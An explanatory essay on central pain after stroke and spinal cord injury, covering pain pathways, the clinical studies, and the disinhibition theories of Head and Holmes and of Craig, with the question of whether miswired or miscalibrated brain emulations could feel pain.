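# Central pain syndromes and what they show about defects in brain emulations

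## How pain is normally produced, and what a brain emulation is

Central pain is pain caused by a lesion or disease of the brain or spinal cord that affects the pathways for bodily sensation. It can follow a stroke or a spinal cord injury, and people who have it often describe burning, freezing or stabbing in a part of the body where no tissue is injured. Brain emulation, a more speculative subject, is the attempt to reproduce a particular brain on a computer by copying its structure and activity. Early emulations are likely to contain mistakes. Because damage to the nervous system alone can cause severe pain, this raises the question of whether a faulty emulation could also be in pain.

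Studies of patients, anatomy and physiology provide a good deal of evidence about damaged nervous systems. Nobody has comparable evidence about emulations, so any conclusion about pain in them is an inference that has to start from how an intact nervous system produces pain.

### Pain and nociception

The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), whose definition the World Health Organization adopted, defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with ...". This 2020 wording replaced a 1979 version that ended with "or described in terms of such damage". *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) explains that the association's task force dropped that phrase because it implied that a creature must be able to talk about its pain, which excluded newborns, people with severe intellectual disabilities and most animals. The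 task force tried "perceived as such damage" but dropped it after critics objected that it might exclude the same groups. The philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues added that the 1979 wording confused being in pain with how others can tell that someone is in pain. The word "resembling" allows an experience to count as pain because of what it is like, even if a doctor finds no injury.

According to one of the notes to the definition, "pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons". This activity is called nociception, which the IASP defines as "the neural process of encoding noxious stimuli", meaning stimuli that damage or threaten to damage normal tissue. Nociception can raise blood pressure or make a hand pull away from a flame, but UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* points out that neither response implies that the person feels pain.

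Clinicians sort pain into three types by its source. Nociceptive pain comes from actual or threatened tissue damage, which activates nerve endings called nociceptors. Neuropathic pain comes from a lesion or disease of the somatosensory system, the nerves and brain regions that serve bodily sensation. Central pain is a type of neuropathic pain. Nociplastic pain comes from altered nociception, without clear evidence of tissue damage or a somatosensory lesion that would explain it.

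Most researchers think pain can occur without nociception. In *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, Cohen, Weisman and Quintner argue that nociception is necessary for pain, though not sufficient. They cite a review that found no confident demonstration of pain without it, and they observe that nociception comes before pain in the vast majority of cases. That observation is weak support, since something that nearly always precedes pain may still not be necessary for it. They also broaden the concept of nociception from the encoding of noxious stimuli to the activation of a "nociceptive apparatus" that includes parts of the immune system. Their position depends heavily on this change, because the broader the apparatus, the harder it is to find a pain that arises without it. Central pain is a difficult case for both sides. If a damaged pathway fires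 with no noxious stimulus anywhere, the IASP's wording excludes that firing from nociception, while a broad enough definition could include it.

### From the nerve ending to the cortex

*Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* (Bergeron, Obaid and colleagues, 2021) describes the textbook pain pathway as a chain of three neurons. When a hand touches a hot pan, ion channels in the skin's nociceptors detect the heat. Fast A-delta fibres, which have an insulating sheath, and slow C fibres, which have none, carry the signal to layers I to V of the dorsal horn, the rear part of the spinal cord's grey matter. There the signal passes to a second neuron, whose fibre crosses to the opposite side of the cord and climbs to the thalamus in the spinothalamic tract, the bundle that carries pain and temperature signals. Because of this crossing, pain caused by a stroke in one half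 of the brain is usually felt on the opposite side of the body.

The thalamus, deep in the brain, passes sensory signals on to the cortex. In the textbook account, the spinothalamic fibres end in two of its nuclei, the ventral posterior lateral and ventral posterior medial, and a third neuron carries the signal from there to the primary somatosensory cortex, the strip of the brain's surface best known for its map of touch.

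In monkeys, only about 5% of the spinothalamic output goes to the primary somatosensory cortex. Dum, Levinthal and Strick (2009), in *The Spinothalamic System Targets Motor and Sensory Areas in the Cerebral Cortex*, infected dorsal horn neurons in Cebus monkeys with a strain of herpes simplex virus that spreads from neuron to neuron in the direction signals travel, then looked for the virus in the cortex. *Contributions of neuroimaging in central poststroke pain* (Lemos, Barbosa and colleagues, 2024) summarises the resulting estimates. About 40% of the output reaches the posterior insula, a region of cortex folded out of sight in the side of the brain. Another 30% reaches the medial parietal operculum, the inner part of the flap that covers the insula, and 25% reaches the mid-cingulate cortex, on the inner face of each hemisphere. These are shares of connections, and an area with few connections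 might still matter a great deal to the experience of pain.

Recordings from people suggest the same thing, though. According to Bergeron and colleagues, the earliest cortical response to a painful laser pulse appears after 180 to 230 milliseconds, in the posterior insula and the second somatosensory cortex, which occupies part of the operculum. The opercular response grows with the strength of the stimulus up to the pain threshold and then tends to level off. The response in the posterior insula does not distinguish between faint stimuli, but it rises throughout the painful range.

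Surgeons preparing patients for epilepsy operations have also stimulated the cortex directly. In one series of 164 patients, stimulation caused pain at only 60 of 4,160 sites, and the painful sites clustered in the same two regions. Another patient had a small malformation in the right posterior insula and had seizures that began with intense burning over the left half of the body. Electrodes recorded abnormal fast activity in the posterior insula, operculum and mid-cingulate cortex just before each attack. The attacks stopped after surgeons destroyed the malformation with heat. In this single case, activity that began in the cortex was enough to produce burning pain, even though nothing had burned the patient's body.

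This evidence does not show that the posterior insula is a pain centre. *Experiencing pain* (2025) proposes that pain corresponds to a complex "signature" of activity, rather than to nociceptors activating a central pain nucleus. Brain imaging fits that view. In 2013, Wager and colleagues used scans of 114 people to derive a measure that predicted how much pain an individual felt. It drew on the insula, the second somatosensory cortex, the thalamus, the hypothalamus and the anterior cingulate cortex.

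Anatomists agree less about the route through the thalamus. *A thalamic nucleus specific for pain and temperature sensation* (Craig, Bushnell and Zhang, 1994) proposed that the thalamus contains a nucleus devoted to these two senses. Later work named this nucleus VMpo, for the posterior part of the ventromedial nucleus, and described a dedicated pathway in which neurons in layer I of the dorsal horn, the source of about half of the spinothalamic fibres in humans, project to VMpo, which projects to the posterior insula. Bergeron and colleagues accept this account. Lemos and colleagues note that other researchers question whether the nucleus exists and that brain imaging has not confidently shown it. *The Consciousness of Pain* takes an intermediate position, describing VMpo as an area that is "not a typical nucleus" but has an important role in nociception and the sense of temperature. The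 disagreement is about whether pain and temperature have their own relay or share the ventral posterior nuclei with touch, and some theories of central pain depend on the answer.

### Where it hurts and how bad it is

Lenz, Casey and colleagues follow a distinction that Melzack and Casey drew in 1968 between the sensory and affective components of pain. The sensory component covers where the pain is, how intense it is and what it feels like. The affective component covers how unpleasant it is and how strongly it drives an animal to escape.

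The brain's wiring partly separates the sensory and aversive components of pain. The lateral thalamus mainly serves the sensory component. Nuclei nearer the midline project to the cingulate and prefrontal cortex, and researchers link these to the aversive component. But all 13 thalamic nuclei recorded in *Hierarchically and Temporally Distinct Ca2+ Signaling Across Thalamic Nuclei During Nociceptive Stimulation* responded to noxious stimuli, with stronger responses in the medial and emotion-related ones. Timing suggests that the brain handles both components at once. In human recordings, the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, responds to painful stimuli as early as the insula does. Bastuji and colleagues concluded that sensory and aversive signals travel in parallel before they converge in the anterior insula.

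Brain damage can impair one component of pain and spare another. In 1928 Schilder and Stengel described a patient who could tell sharp from dull anywhere on the body but did not find painful stimuli unpleasant. Neurologists call this condition pain asymbolia. Bergeron and colleagues count only about 30 reported cases, so generalisations from it are uncertain. But the six patients Berthier and colleagues described in 1988 all had damage that included the insula, and all could still identify a stimulus as painful. Norman Geschwind proposed that the damage breaks a connection, so that sensory cortex still registers the stimulus but its signals no longer reach the limbic system, the group of structures that includes the amygdala.

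### Turning the signal up and down

Signals also travel from the brain to the spinal cord. *The descending modulation of pain* (2025) describes a system of circuits that can strengthen or weaken nociceptive signals in the cord, depending on the circuits' combined output. The periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain, is one of the main parts of this system and also belongs to the body's own opioid system.

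The cortex contributes to this control. *Multiple Posterior Insula Projections to the Brainstem Descending Pain Modulatory System* reports that, in four mice, the posterior insula sent dense fibres to the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem relay in this system, but none to the parts of the spinal cord examined. The insula therefore probably influences the cord through the brainstem. Bergeron and colleagues describe another mouse experiment, which used light to activate the projection from the posterior insula to the dorsal raphe, also in the brainstem. The mice became hypersensitive to pain and stayed so even without nociceptive input. Switching the projection off prevented the hypersensitivity.

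In physiology, gain is how strongly the output of a neuron or circuit grows with its input. Increased gain can appear in patients as hyperalgesia, which is stronger than normal pain from a stimulus that normally hurts, or as allodynia, which is pain from something normally painless, such as light touch or mild cold. In central sensitization, the pain-signalling neurons of the spinal cord and brain become lastingly more responsive, so that ordinary or weak input produces pain. Brain stimulation can also change gain. In six epilepsy patients, ten minutes of high-frequency stimulation of the insula raised the temperature at which heat began to hurt but did not change the threshold for painful pressure.

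### Emulations and their faults

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model built to reproduce a particular brain's function by copying its structure and dynamics. A partial emulation copies only some regions. This copying distinguishes emulations from other programs that behave like people. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares language models to airplanes, which fly without the feathers and muscles of birds; an emulation would need the equivalent of the feathers. According to the essay, any viable emulation must contain a wiring diagram of the connections between neurons, some of the brain's other cells and its hormone-like modulators, accurate neural activity, and the changes that activity makes to the wiring.

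No existing model has all of these. Researchers have modelled every neuron in the brains of worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies. The fly model, which a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2024, used the traced wiring of about 140,000 neurons. Each digital neuron computed its firing rate from its inputs, the strengths of its connections and whether those connections excited or inhibited it. When the group fed simulated sugar signals to the taste neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. Researchers have modelled only single regions of the mouse brain, such as 50,000 neurons of visual cortex. In 2024, a team at Fudan University simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain for about five minutes of biological time, at 1/120th of natural speed. However, the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan about a million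 times too coarse to show it.

A program like the fly model can have errors in its connections or in its numbers. A miswired emulation has missing, extra or misrouted connections. For example, the software tracing a scanned spinal cord might confuse two thin fibres lying side by side and attach a touch fibre to a spinothalamic neuron that should receive only nociceptive input. A light stroke on the emulated hand would then send activity up the pain pathway. A miscalibrated emulation has the right connections but the wrong strengths, thresholds or other settings. For example, the modellers might set the inhibitory connections in the dorsal horn at half their proper strength. Neurons that should barely respond to a light stroke would then fire as they would for a burn. In both of these invented examples, the emulated brain would receive a signal like one that accompanies allodynia in a patient.

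Real projects will probably mix the two faults. The Fudan team guessed at connections and also cut the number of synapses per neuron to an average of 600, a fifth to a tenth of the true figure. Modellers may also fill gaps in a scan from the literature, where a dispute like the one over VMpo could lead to a misrouted connection. A partial emulation that includes the thalamus and cortex but not the spinal cord has no afferent input, the stream of signals that normally arrives from the body, unless someone supplies a substitute. Without one, it would be running in a condition that never occurs in an intact brain, even if every connection and setting inside it were correct.

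## Pain after stroke and spinal cord injury

In 1906 the French neurologists Jules Dejerine and Gustave Roussy described a set of symptoms that follows damage to the thalamus. According to *A hiatus in the rivalry between Pierre Marie and Jules Dejerine* (2024), a history of early research on sensory disorders, patients had mild weakness and a lasting loss of skin sensation on one side of the body, poor coordination, and involuntary writhing movements. They also had attacks of intolerable pain on the weak side.

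Stewart (1907), in *Thalamic Hemiplegia*, described a man of 51 who had suddenly become weak in the right side of his face and his right arm and leg seven years earlier. He could move normally again within weeks, but his sensation did not recover. His right side was dull to touch and pain, but heat and cold felt too strong there. He could not recognise an object in his right hand without looking at it. He also had attacks of burning or stabbing pain in the right side of his face and his right limbs, which had grown worse over the years and which no painkiller had relieved.

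Stewart inferred the location of the damage from this pattern. The fibres for movement and sensation run close together through much of the brain, so a stroke that permanently damages one set usually damages the other. He argued that only a lesion in the rear outer part of the thalamus could spare movement and still cause such pain, and noted that Dejerine and Roussy had found damage there in several similar patients. Modern patients whose lesions doctors can see show the same pattern. *Case Report* (2026) describes an adolescent with a stroke in the left posterior thalamus. She regained most of the strength in her right side while in hospital, but cold still caused pain on that side, and a later scan showed permanent tissue loss at the site of the stroke.

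Stewart was wrong to confine the condition to the thalamus. Lemos and colleagues report central pain after strokes in the brainstem and in two areas he had specifically ruled out, the cortex and the internal capsule (a band of white matter beside the thalamus). Neurologists now think that a stroke anywhere along the spinothalamic tract or its continuation to the cortex can cause the same syndrome, though some sites carry a much higher risk than others. According to *Management of Central Poststroke Pain* (Tamasauskas, Silva-Passadouro and colleagues, 2025), clinicians replaced the name Dejerine–Roussy syndrome with central post-stroke pain as they recognised more variations. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases still uses the old name. Thalamic pain now means the form that follows a stroke in the thalamus.

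### Symptoms and diagnosis

Patients often describe the pain as burning, freezing, stabbing or electric. It can arise spontaneously or be set off by a light touch or mild cold, and many patients have both kinds. *Stroke-Induced Central Pain* (Mohanan, Nithya and colleagues, 2023) summarises a study of 39 patients by Barbosa and colleagues in which 82% reported burning, 67% tingling and 64% pain from cold. The proportions vary a good deal between small samples. In *Somatosensory Profile of Central Post Stroke Pain of Thalamic Origin* (Berati, Enz and colleagues, 2025), only 36% of the thalamic patients chose "burning" on a questionnaire, and nearly as many chose "dull", "dragging" or "jabbing". Asked how the pain affected them, 40% chose "torturing". Three quarters had constant pain, and some of them also had attacks.

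The pain is usually moderate to severe. Tamasauskas and colleagues give a typical range of 64 to 70 on a scale from 0 (no pain) to 100 (the worst imaginable). The patients of Berati and colleagues averaged 5 out of 10, but half were taking something for their symptoms. The condition can last for life. People who have it are more likely than other stroke survivors to develop depression, insomnia or drug dependency, and have a higher risk of suicide.

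No blood test or scan can identify central post-stroke pain, so doctors diagnose it from the patient's history, an examination and the exclusion of alternatives. Lemos and colleagues set out one widely used list of criteria. Four are mandatory:

- The pain is in a part of the body that corresponds to the lesion.
- The patient's history suggests a stroke, and the pain began at the time of the stroke or afterwards.
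- Either imaging confirms the stroke or an examination finds abnormal sensation in the affected area.
- Doctors have excluded other causes of the pain.

Other findings support the diagnosis but are not required for it. The pain may be unrelated to movement, inflammation or local tissue damage, the patient may describe it with typical words such as "burning", and touch or cold on the skin may cause pain or an unpleasant abnormal sensation.

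The third mandatory criterion allows a diagnosis in someone whose sensation seems normal, as long as a scan shows the stroke. Berati and colleagues examined 16 patients, all of whom met the criteria, and detected no numbness in five of them.

### How common it is and how well it responds to treatment

About 11% of stroke patients develop central pain, according to a pooled estimate cited in *Pharmacotherapies for Central Post-Stroke Pain* (2022). Lemos and colleagues put the figure at up to 18% among patients whose stroke affected sensation. Estimates from individual studies range from 1% to 35%, according to Mohanan and colleagues. The largest study, which followed 15,754 people with ischaemic strokes (those caused by a blocked vessel), found central pain in only 2.7% after a year. *Prevalence and Clinical Patterns of Central Post-stroke Pain Syndrome* (Gulati, Sara and colleagues, 2026),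 a hospital study, found it in 100 of 720 patients, or 13.9%.

Part of the spread comes from how strictly researchers define the condition. *Opioids in Post-stroke Pain* reports a population-based study that found definite central pain in 3.5% of patients, definite or probable central pain in 5.8%, and something resembling it in 6.7%. Even the loosest definition gives a figure well below 11%, so definitions cannot account for the whole range. Studies also include different mixtures of lesions and examine patients at different times after the stroke, which matters because the pain can begin months later. A hospital that treats many severe strokes will probably find more central pain than a survey of a whole population.

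Drugs help some patients, but usually not much. Tamasauskas and colleagues reviewed 42 treatment studies with 1,451 participants, but only 12 reported the data needed to compare a treatment with a control group. In those 12, drugs reduced pain by 0.36 standard deviations more than the control did (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.68), which is a small effect. Electrical or magnetic stimulation of the nervous system did somewhat better, at 0.64. Physical treatments such as acupuncture had no statistically significant effect.

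The same review reports a more encouraging result from another group of studies, in which patients who took drugs had an average fall in pain of 58%. But this analysis did not subtract the change in a control group, so it cannot separate the effect of a drug from a placebo response or from pain that would have eased anyway. Placebo responses can be substantial in these patients. *Neuromodulation approaches and applications in the management of post-stroke pain* (Cox, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 17 patients received magnetic stimulation at two sites on the cortex and a sham version. Stimulation at either site and the sham all reduced pain by roughly 17% to 20% in the short term.

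*A Nutritional Supplement as Adjuvant of Gabapentinoids for Adults with Neuropathic Pain* describes the outlook for central pain after a stroke or spinal cord injury. The pain rarely disappears, and even a useful response to treatment is often a drop of at most two points on a ten-point scale. Drugs that work for damaged peripheral nerves often fail. This poor response is weak evidence that the source of the pain is outside the tissue where the patient feels it, because many other kinds of chronic pain also respond poorly to drugs.

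### Pain where sensation is dulled

Damage to the spinothalamic tract should reduce sensitivity to pain, heat and cold, and many patients with central pain do feel less when tested. Lemos and colleagues report that these patients have a reduced sense of pinprick and cold, and that the pain is in the areas where sensation is lost or disturbed. A patient may barely notice a pin on the back of the hand and yet feel that the hand is burning. Any account of central pain has to explain how damage to a pathway can both reduce the response to painful stimuli and produce pain.

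Dulled sensation does not always accompany the pain, though, and two studies from 2025 show that the relationship is complicated. Berati and colleagues compared 16 patients who had thalamic pain with 14 people who had had a thalamic stroke at least two years earlier without developing pain. They also tested 12 healthy people. Any sensory change that both stroke groups share probably comes from the stroke and does not explain the pain.

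The researchers tested the back of each participant's hand. A small device warmed or cooled the skin from 32°C by one degree per second until the participant noticed a change or felt pain. The researchers used fine filaments to measure the lightest touch a participant could detect, and blunt needles to measure the force at which a prick became painful. They then adjusted every score for age and sex.

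In this study, patients with thalamic pain did no worse than pain-free stroke patients on any temperature test, although earlier studies had linked central pain to altered temperature sensation, especially of cold. Both groups needed a larger change between warm and cold than healthy people did to notice it. The two groups differed in their sensitivity to touch and pinprick. Patients with pain needed an average force of 9.9 millinewtons to detect a touch, compared with 5.2 for the pain-free patients. They felt a pinprick as painful at 42 millinewtons, while the pain-free patients did at 85.

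Patients with thalamic pain were more sensitive to pinprick than pain-free stroke patients, but about as sensitive as healthy people, whose threshold was 49 millinewtons. The pain-free patients may have lost more of their sensitivity to pinprick, while those with pain kept theirs. This interpretation is speculative, because the difference between the pain-free stroke patients and the healthy group fell just short of statistical significance.

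Neither of the main results, for touch and pinprick, was statistically significant after Berati and colleagues corrected for their twelve comparisons (the corrected p-value was 0.058 for each). With so few patients, the study could easily have missed a real difference in temperature sensation. The researchers also tested only the hand, where three of the patients with thalamic pain had no pain.

Igawa, Osumi and colleagues (2025), in *Pathological features of post-stroke pain*, studied a more varied group of 70 stroke patients in Japan. They classified 24 as having central pain, 26 as having other pain, mostly from joints and muscles, and 20 as having no pain. For patients with pain, they tested the most painful area and the same place on the other side of the body. The stimuli included plates at four temperatures, each held against the skin for three seconds. The table gives the proportion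 of each group with an abnormal response.

| Response | Central pain (24) | Other pain (26) | No pain (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain from a cool plate (22°C) | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Pain from a cold plate (8°C) | 50% | 4% | 0% |
| Pain from light stroking | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Dulled sense of cold (8°C) | 50% | 12% | 15% |
| Dulled sense of heat (45°C) | 67% | 23% | 20% |
| Dulled sense of touch | 75% | 39% | 15% |
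| Joint pain on movement | 42% | 88% | 0% |

Unlike the Swiss study, this one found a large difference in temperature sensation between patients with central pain and those without pain. The researchers tested the painful area itself in most patients, which may explain some of the disagreement, and they included strokes outside the thalamus. In a statistical model, a dulled sense of cold was associated with about 20 times the odds of central pain, and exaggerated pain from cold with about 14 times the odds. These estimates are very imprecise, and the confidence interval for the second runs from 1.1 to 163.

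The groups also differed partly because of how Igawa and colleagues formed them. Their criteria for central pain included a sensory abnormality that matched the lesion, so patients with central pain were bound to have more abnormal sensation than the others. Their definition of the other group included pain on moving a joint, so that group's strong association with joint pain is unsurprising. The study is still a useful description of central pain, but it cannot show how well cold sensation would identify central pain in patients who had not already been sorted by their sensation.

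The way the researchers collected ratings also affects the apparent paradox. Half of the patients with central pain had a dulled sense of cold at 8°C, and half felt exaggerated pain at the same temperature. These may be largely different patients, because the researchers asked those who found the plate painful to rate the pain, and asked only the others to rate how cold it felt.

Comparing numbness and pain by body region gives better evidence that they can occur together. Berati and colleagues divided the body into eight segments and recorded where each patient had pain and where a cotton swab felt faint. They found pain in 77% of the numb regions but numbness in only 35% of the painful regions, many of which had normal sensation when a neurologist examined them. Half of the stroke patients without pain also had some numbness. Loss of sensation therefore often accompanies central pain but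 does not seem to be enough to cause it, and patients can have the pain without any loss that a bedside examination detects.

### Pain after spinal cord injury

A spinal cord injury can interrupt the spinothalamic tract before it reaches the brain. Doctors describe the height of the injury by its neurological level, the lowest segment of the cord that still works normally. Each segment serves a strip of skin called a dermatome, so a doctor can find the level by testing sensation from the head downwards.

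*The Impact of Activity-Based Interventions on Neuropathic Pain* uses the usual division of neuropathic pain after spinal cord injury into at-level and below-level pain. At-level pain is felt in the dermatome at the neurological level or in the three dermatomes below it, and below-level pain is felt more than three dermatomes below that level. Someone whose neurological level is at the navel might have at-level pain as a tight band around the waist and below-level pain as burning in the feet.

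Pain felt at the level of a spinal cord injury and pain felt below it may have different sources. An injury that crushes the cord can also crush the nerve roots that enter it at the same height. These roots belong to the peripheral nervous system, so at-level pain may come from the roots, the cord or both. Damaged roots at the waist cannot easily explain burning in the feet, so below-level pain is the clearer case of central pain.

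Neuropathic pain is far more common after spinal cord injury than after stroke. *Long-term outcome and predictors of neurological recovery in cervical spinal cord injury* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that put its prevalence after spinal cord injury at 53%. The paper's own patients, who had neck injuries and a median age of 64, had a rate of 47%, and a Swedish study of 456 people found 45.7%. *Evaluation of the Relationship Between Pain and Functional Status* (2025) found 41.7%. It also mentions a review in which earlier figures ranged from 11% to 96% because the studies differed in design, patients and ways of assessing pain. The recent estimates are much closer together, at roughly half of all patients.

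Fewer studies separate the two types. *Vitamin D deficiency and neuropathic pain in chronic spinal cord injury* (2025) does, and it found neuropathic pain in 96 of 182 people. Of these, 49 had at-level pain and 36, about one in five of the whole sample, had below-level pain. The other 11 had diffuse pain that the researchers could not definitely attribute to the injury. The most common descriptions were burning (43%) and electric shocks (29%), much as they are after a stroke.

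The pain is often severe and tends to persist. Up to 80% of neuropathic pain that starts in the first year becomes chronic, according to *The Impact of Activity-Based Interventions on Neuropathic Pain*. In a 2023 study of 15 people with spinal cord injuries, *Noxious radiant heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes*, the eight with below-level neuropathic pain rated it 6.4 out of 10 on average.

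Some people feel pain below a spinal cord injury that doctors classify as complete, meaning that the patient has no sensation or voluntary movement in the lowest segments of the cord. They may be unable to feel a touch or a pinprick on the foot and still feel the foot burning. This is a more extreme version of the pain in numb skin that follows some strokes.

Pain of some kind is common in people with complete injuries. Mashola, Korkie and Mothabeng (2022), in *The presence of pain in community-dwelling South African manual wheelchair users*, surveyed 122 people and found that 104 had pain. About 78% of those 104 had complete injuries. These figures include pain above the injury, such as sore shoulders from pushing a wheelchair, so they don't give the rate of below-level pain.

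Doctors call a spinal cord injury "complete" based on an examination, but a few nerve fibres may still cross the injury. These fibres may carry weak signals that the patient cannot feel as touch or pinprick but that might contribute to the pain. So pain below a complete injury does not by itself prove that the brain can produce pain without input from the body. Researchers have tested this more directly by blocking nerves with anaesthetic.

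### The lesion, the body map and other causes of pain

These conditions are good evidence that damage to the nervous system can cause pain because, in a clear case, doctors know where the damage is and the tissue that hurts is healthy. A stroke destroys tissue in the brain, but the patient feels the pain in an arm or a leg. Brain tissue has no nociceptors, so the pain does not simply come from the injured tissue itself.

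The location of the pain also usually matches the location of the lesion. *Pure sensory syndromes and post-stroke pain secondary to bilateral thalamic lacunar infarcts* (Alstadhaug and Prytz, 2012) describes a 48-year-old woman who had a small stroke in the right thalamus and within hours developed abnormal sensation over the whole left side of her body. A few days later she had a matching stroke in the left thalamus and gradually developed nearly the same symptoms on the right. She was left with severe pain on both sides. An injury to the skin or muscles is unlikely to follow this sequence. She had diabetes, which can damage peripheral nerves, but that damage typically starts in both feet and develops over years.

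In group studies, the match between lesion and pain is less impressive than it looks, because patients whose pain does not match their lesion do not receive the diagnosis. Even among diagnosed patients, the match is imperfect. Five of the 16 patients studied by Berati and colleagues also had pain on the same side as their stroke, where the damaged pathway should have had little effect. The researchers suggest that changes had spread beyond the area the stroke destroyed, but some of this additional pain may have had an ordinary cause.

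Pain after a stroke often has ordinary causes. Cox and colleagues explain that a weak arm can lead to a painful shoulder because the muscles no longer hold the joint in its normal position, so it moves badly and strains the surrounding tissue. Spasticity, stiffness that develops when the brain loses some control over spinal reflexes, adds to the problem. Joints that stay still for too long can also become fixed and sore. The stroke is the original cause of the pain in these patients, but the signal still comes from nociceptors in the shoulder or limb, so the pain is nociceptive, not central.

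In the study by Igawa and colleagues, 42% of the patients with central pain also had joint pain when they moved. *Pain Following Stroke* (2011) notes that many stroke survivors have several types of pain at once and that many had chronic pain before the stroke. This makes it hard to tell how much of a patient's suffering is central. Doctors can partly separate the types by moving the joint, since pain that appears only on movement is probably mechanical, and by checking whether light touch or mild cold hurts.

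Pain after a spinal cord injury can also be nociceptive rather than neuropathic. *The gut-brain axis and beyond* attributes most of the nociceptive pain after these injuries to overuse of the upper body, weak muscles, poor posture and spasticity. Researchers often identify neuropathic pain with short questionnaires, which can be wrong. In the study of 15 people with spinal cord injuries, researchers rejected the questionnaire result in two cases after a full clinical assessment. Below-level pain in a limb with no sensation is less likely to be nociceptive, because the patient would not ordinarily feel a strained muscle there.

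Damage to peripheral nerves is harder to exclude, because it also causes burning pain and numbness. Berati and colleagues dropped one candidate who had strokes in both thalami and pain in both legs, because damage to the small fibres in the legs probably caused the pain. Two of the 16 patients they kept had mild signs of peripheral nerve damage in the feet, but it caused no pain, and they tested the hand partly because such damage affects it less often. Peripheral damage could explain burning feet in an individual patient, but it does not explain well why pain appears in one half of the body after a stroke in the opposite half of the brain.

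## The view that the damaged circuit produces the pain by itself

On the simplest account of central pain, the lesion changes the circuit around it, and the altered circuit generates the activity that the patient feels as pain. Researchers have proposed two ways this could happen. The lesion may remove inhibition that normally keeps a pain pathway quiet (disinhibition), or neurons that have lost their usual input may begin to fire abnormally by themselves. Both could happen in the same patient, but only the disinhibited pathway still needs something to excite it.

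### The release theory

In 1911 the neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes published a study of patients with pain after damage to the thalamus. They relied on the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson's principle that a lesion only takes functions away and so cannot directly create a new symptom. On this view, a new pain must come from surviving tissue that the destroyed part used to hold in check.

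Craig (1998), in *A New Version of the Thalamic Disinhibition Hypothesis of Central Pain*, explains how Head and Holmes applied this principle. Because their patients had lost some of their sense of pain and temperature, Head and Holmes inferred that the rear outer part of the thalamus contains a relay for these senses. They placed an "essential centre" for feeling pain in the medial thalamus, nearer the midline, which the strokes had spared. In their account, the outer relay normally inhibits this centre. When a stroke destroys the relay, the patient loses sensation and the centre becomes overactive, which causes the pain.

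Head and Holmes thought the inhibition ran directly from the outer thalamus to the medial thalamus, but few such connections exist. Other researchers later suggested an indirect route through the thalamic reticular nucleus, a thin shell of inhibitory neurons around the thalamus. Craig replied that anatomical evidence for this route in primates was also lacking.

The other fault is that Head and Holmes seem to have believed that the medial centre received both its inhibition and its excitation from the outer relay. A stroke that destroyed the relay should then have removed both and left the centre silent. Later authors tried to fix this by proposing a separate source of excitation for the centre. In the version that Mohanan and colleagues describe, the spinothalamic tract has a fast, evolutionarily recent part and an older part that reaches the thalamus through the brainstem. Losing the fast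 part removes a control on the older one, which still carries signals.

### Craig's proposal about cold

Craig, the anatomist who had proposed the disputed thalamic nucleus VMpo, also explained the pain as a release from inhibition, but he thought the inhibition had a different source. He argued that signals about harmless cooling normally suppress burning pain.

His proposal depends on two types of neuron in layer I of the dorsal horn. COLD cells respond only to cooling and begin to fire when skin temperature falls below about 34°C. HPC cells respond to heat, pinch and cold, and their threshold for cold is about 24°C. COLD cells are more active in mild cold, but HPC cells become more active than COLD cells below about 15°C, where cold normally starts to hurt.

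Craig proposed that COLD signals travel through VMpo to the insula, that HPC signals travel through the medial thalamus to the anterior cingulate cortex, and that COLD activity inhibits the HPC pathway somewhere above the spinal cord. Water at 20°C therefore feels cool, even though some HPC cells are firing. If a stroke cuts the COLD pathway, the same HPC activity is no longer inhibited, and the patient feels a burning, icy pain. This would explain why mild cold hurts many patients, and why the pain tends to be where the sense of temperature is weakest.

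Experiments on healthy people support the idea that cold signals mask burning. Pressure on a nerve in the arm can block its A fibres, which carry the sense of cold, while the slower C fibres keep working. The skin then loses its sense of cold, and cooling it causes burning pain at temperatures as high as 24°C. Some clinical observations also fit the idea. More than two thirds of Head and Holmes's thalamic patients felt better when they went into a warm room. Small doses of propofol, an anaesthetic that strengthens inhibition in the brain, can briefly relieve central pain, but the drug acts too widely for this relief to identify which inhibition the patient had lost.

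### A worked example

Suppose a pain channel receives 20 units of excitatory drive and the cold channel subtracts 15 units of inhibition, leaving 5. The pain channel responds only to the amount above a threshold of 10, so it is silent. If a stroke destroys the cold channel, the full 20 units reach the pain channel and its output rises to 10, even though the drive has not changed and nothing has happened to the body.

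A partial loss has a smaller effect. If the cold channel still supplies half its inhibition, or 7.5 units, the pain channel is left with 12.5 and its output is 2.5. Modellers could make the same change in an emulation by omitting the cold channel or setting its inhibitory strength too low.

The 20 units still need a source. Without the inhibition, a drive of zero or 8 still produces no output, because both are below the threshold. Disinhibition can explain why a signal that used to be harmless now hurts, but not where the signal comes from.

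The body is one possible source. HPC cells respond to ordinary cool temperatures, and Craig noted that the most painful area is often colder than the skin around it and has narrowed blood vessels. He conjectured that poor blood flow in deep tissue excites HPC cells, which cause the vessels to narrow further. If he is right, the lesion makes the pain possible and the body keeps it going.

The drive could also start inside the nervous system. The review *Neuropathic Pain in the Emergency Setting* holds that central pain requires both a spinothalamic lesion and overexcitability in the surviving spinothalamic fibres, which develops either because they have lost input or because the brain no longer inhibits them. The thalamus could also supply the drive if its neurons begin to fire without input.

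### The thermal grill

The best-known evidence for Craig's proposal is an illusion that the Swedish physiologist Torsten Thunberg described in 1896. He pressed interlocking warm and cool spiral tubes against the skin. Neither temperature was harmful, but together they felt very hot. The modern version uses a grill of alternating warm and cool bars, and many people find it painful.

Craig and Catherine Bushnell studied the illusion in 1994 with bars at 20°C and 40°C. They recorded from spinothalamic neurons in layer I of the spinal cord in cats and measured how human volunteers perceived the same stimulus. The cool bars alone excited both COLD and HPC cells. When the researchers added the warm bars, COLD cell activity fell by half and HPC cell activity did not change. The grill therefore shifted the balance towards HPC cells, as painful cold does.

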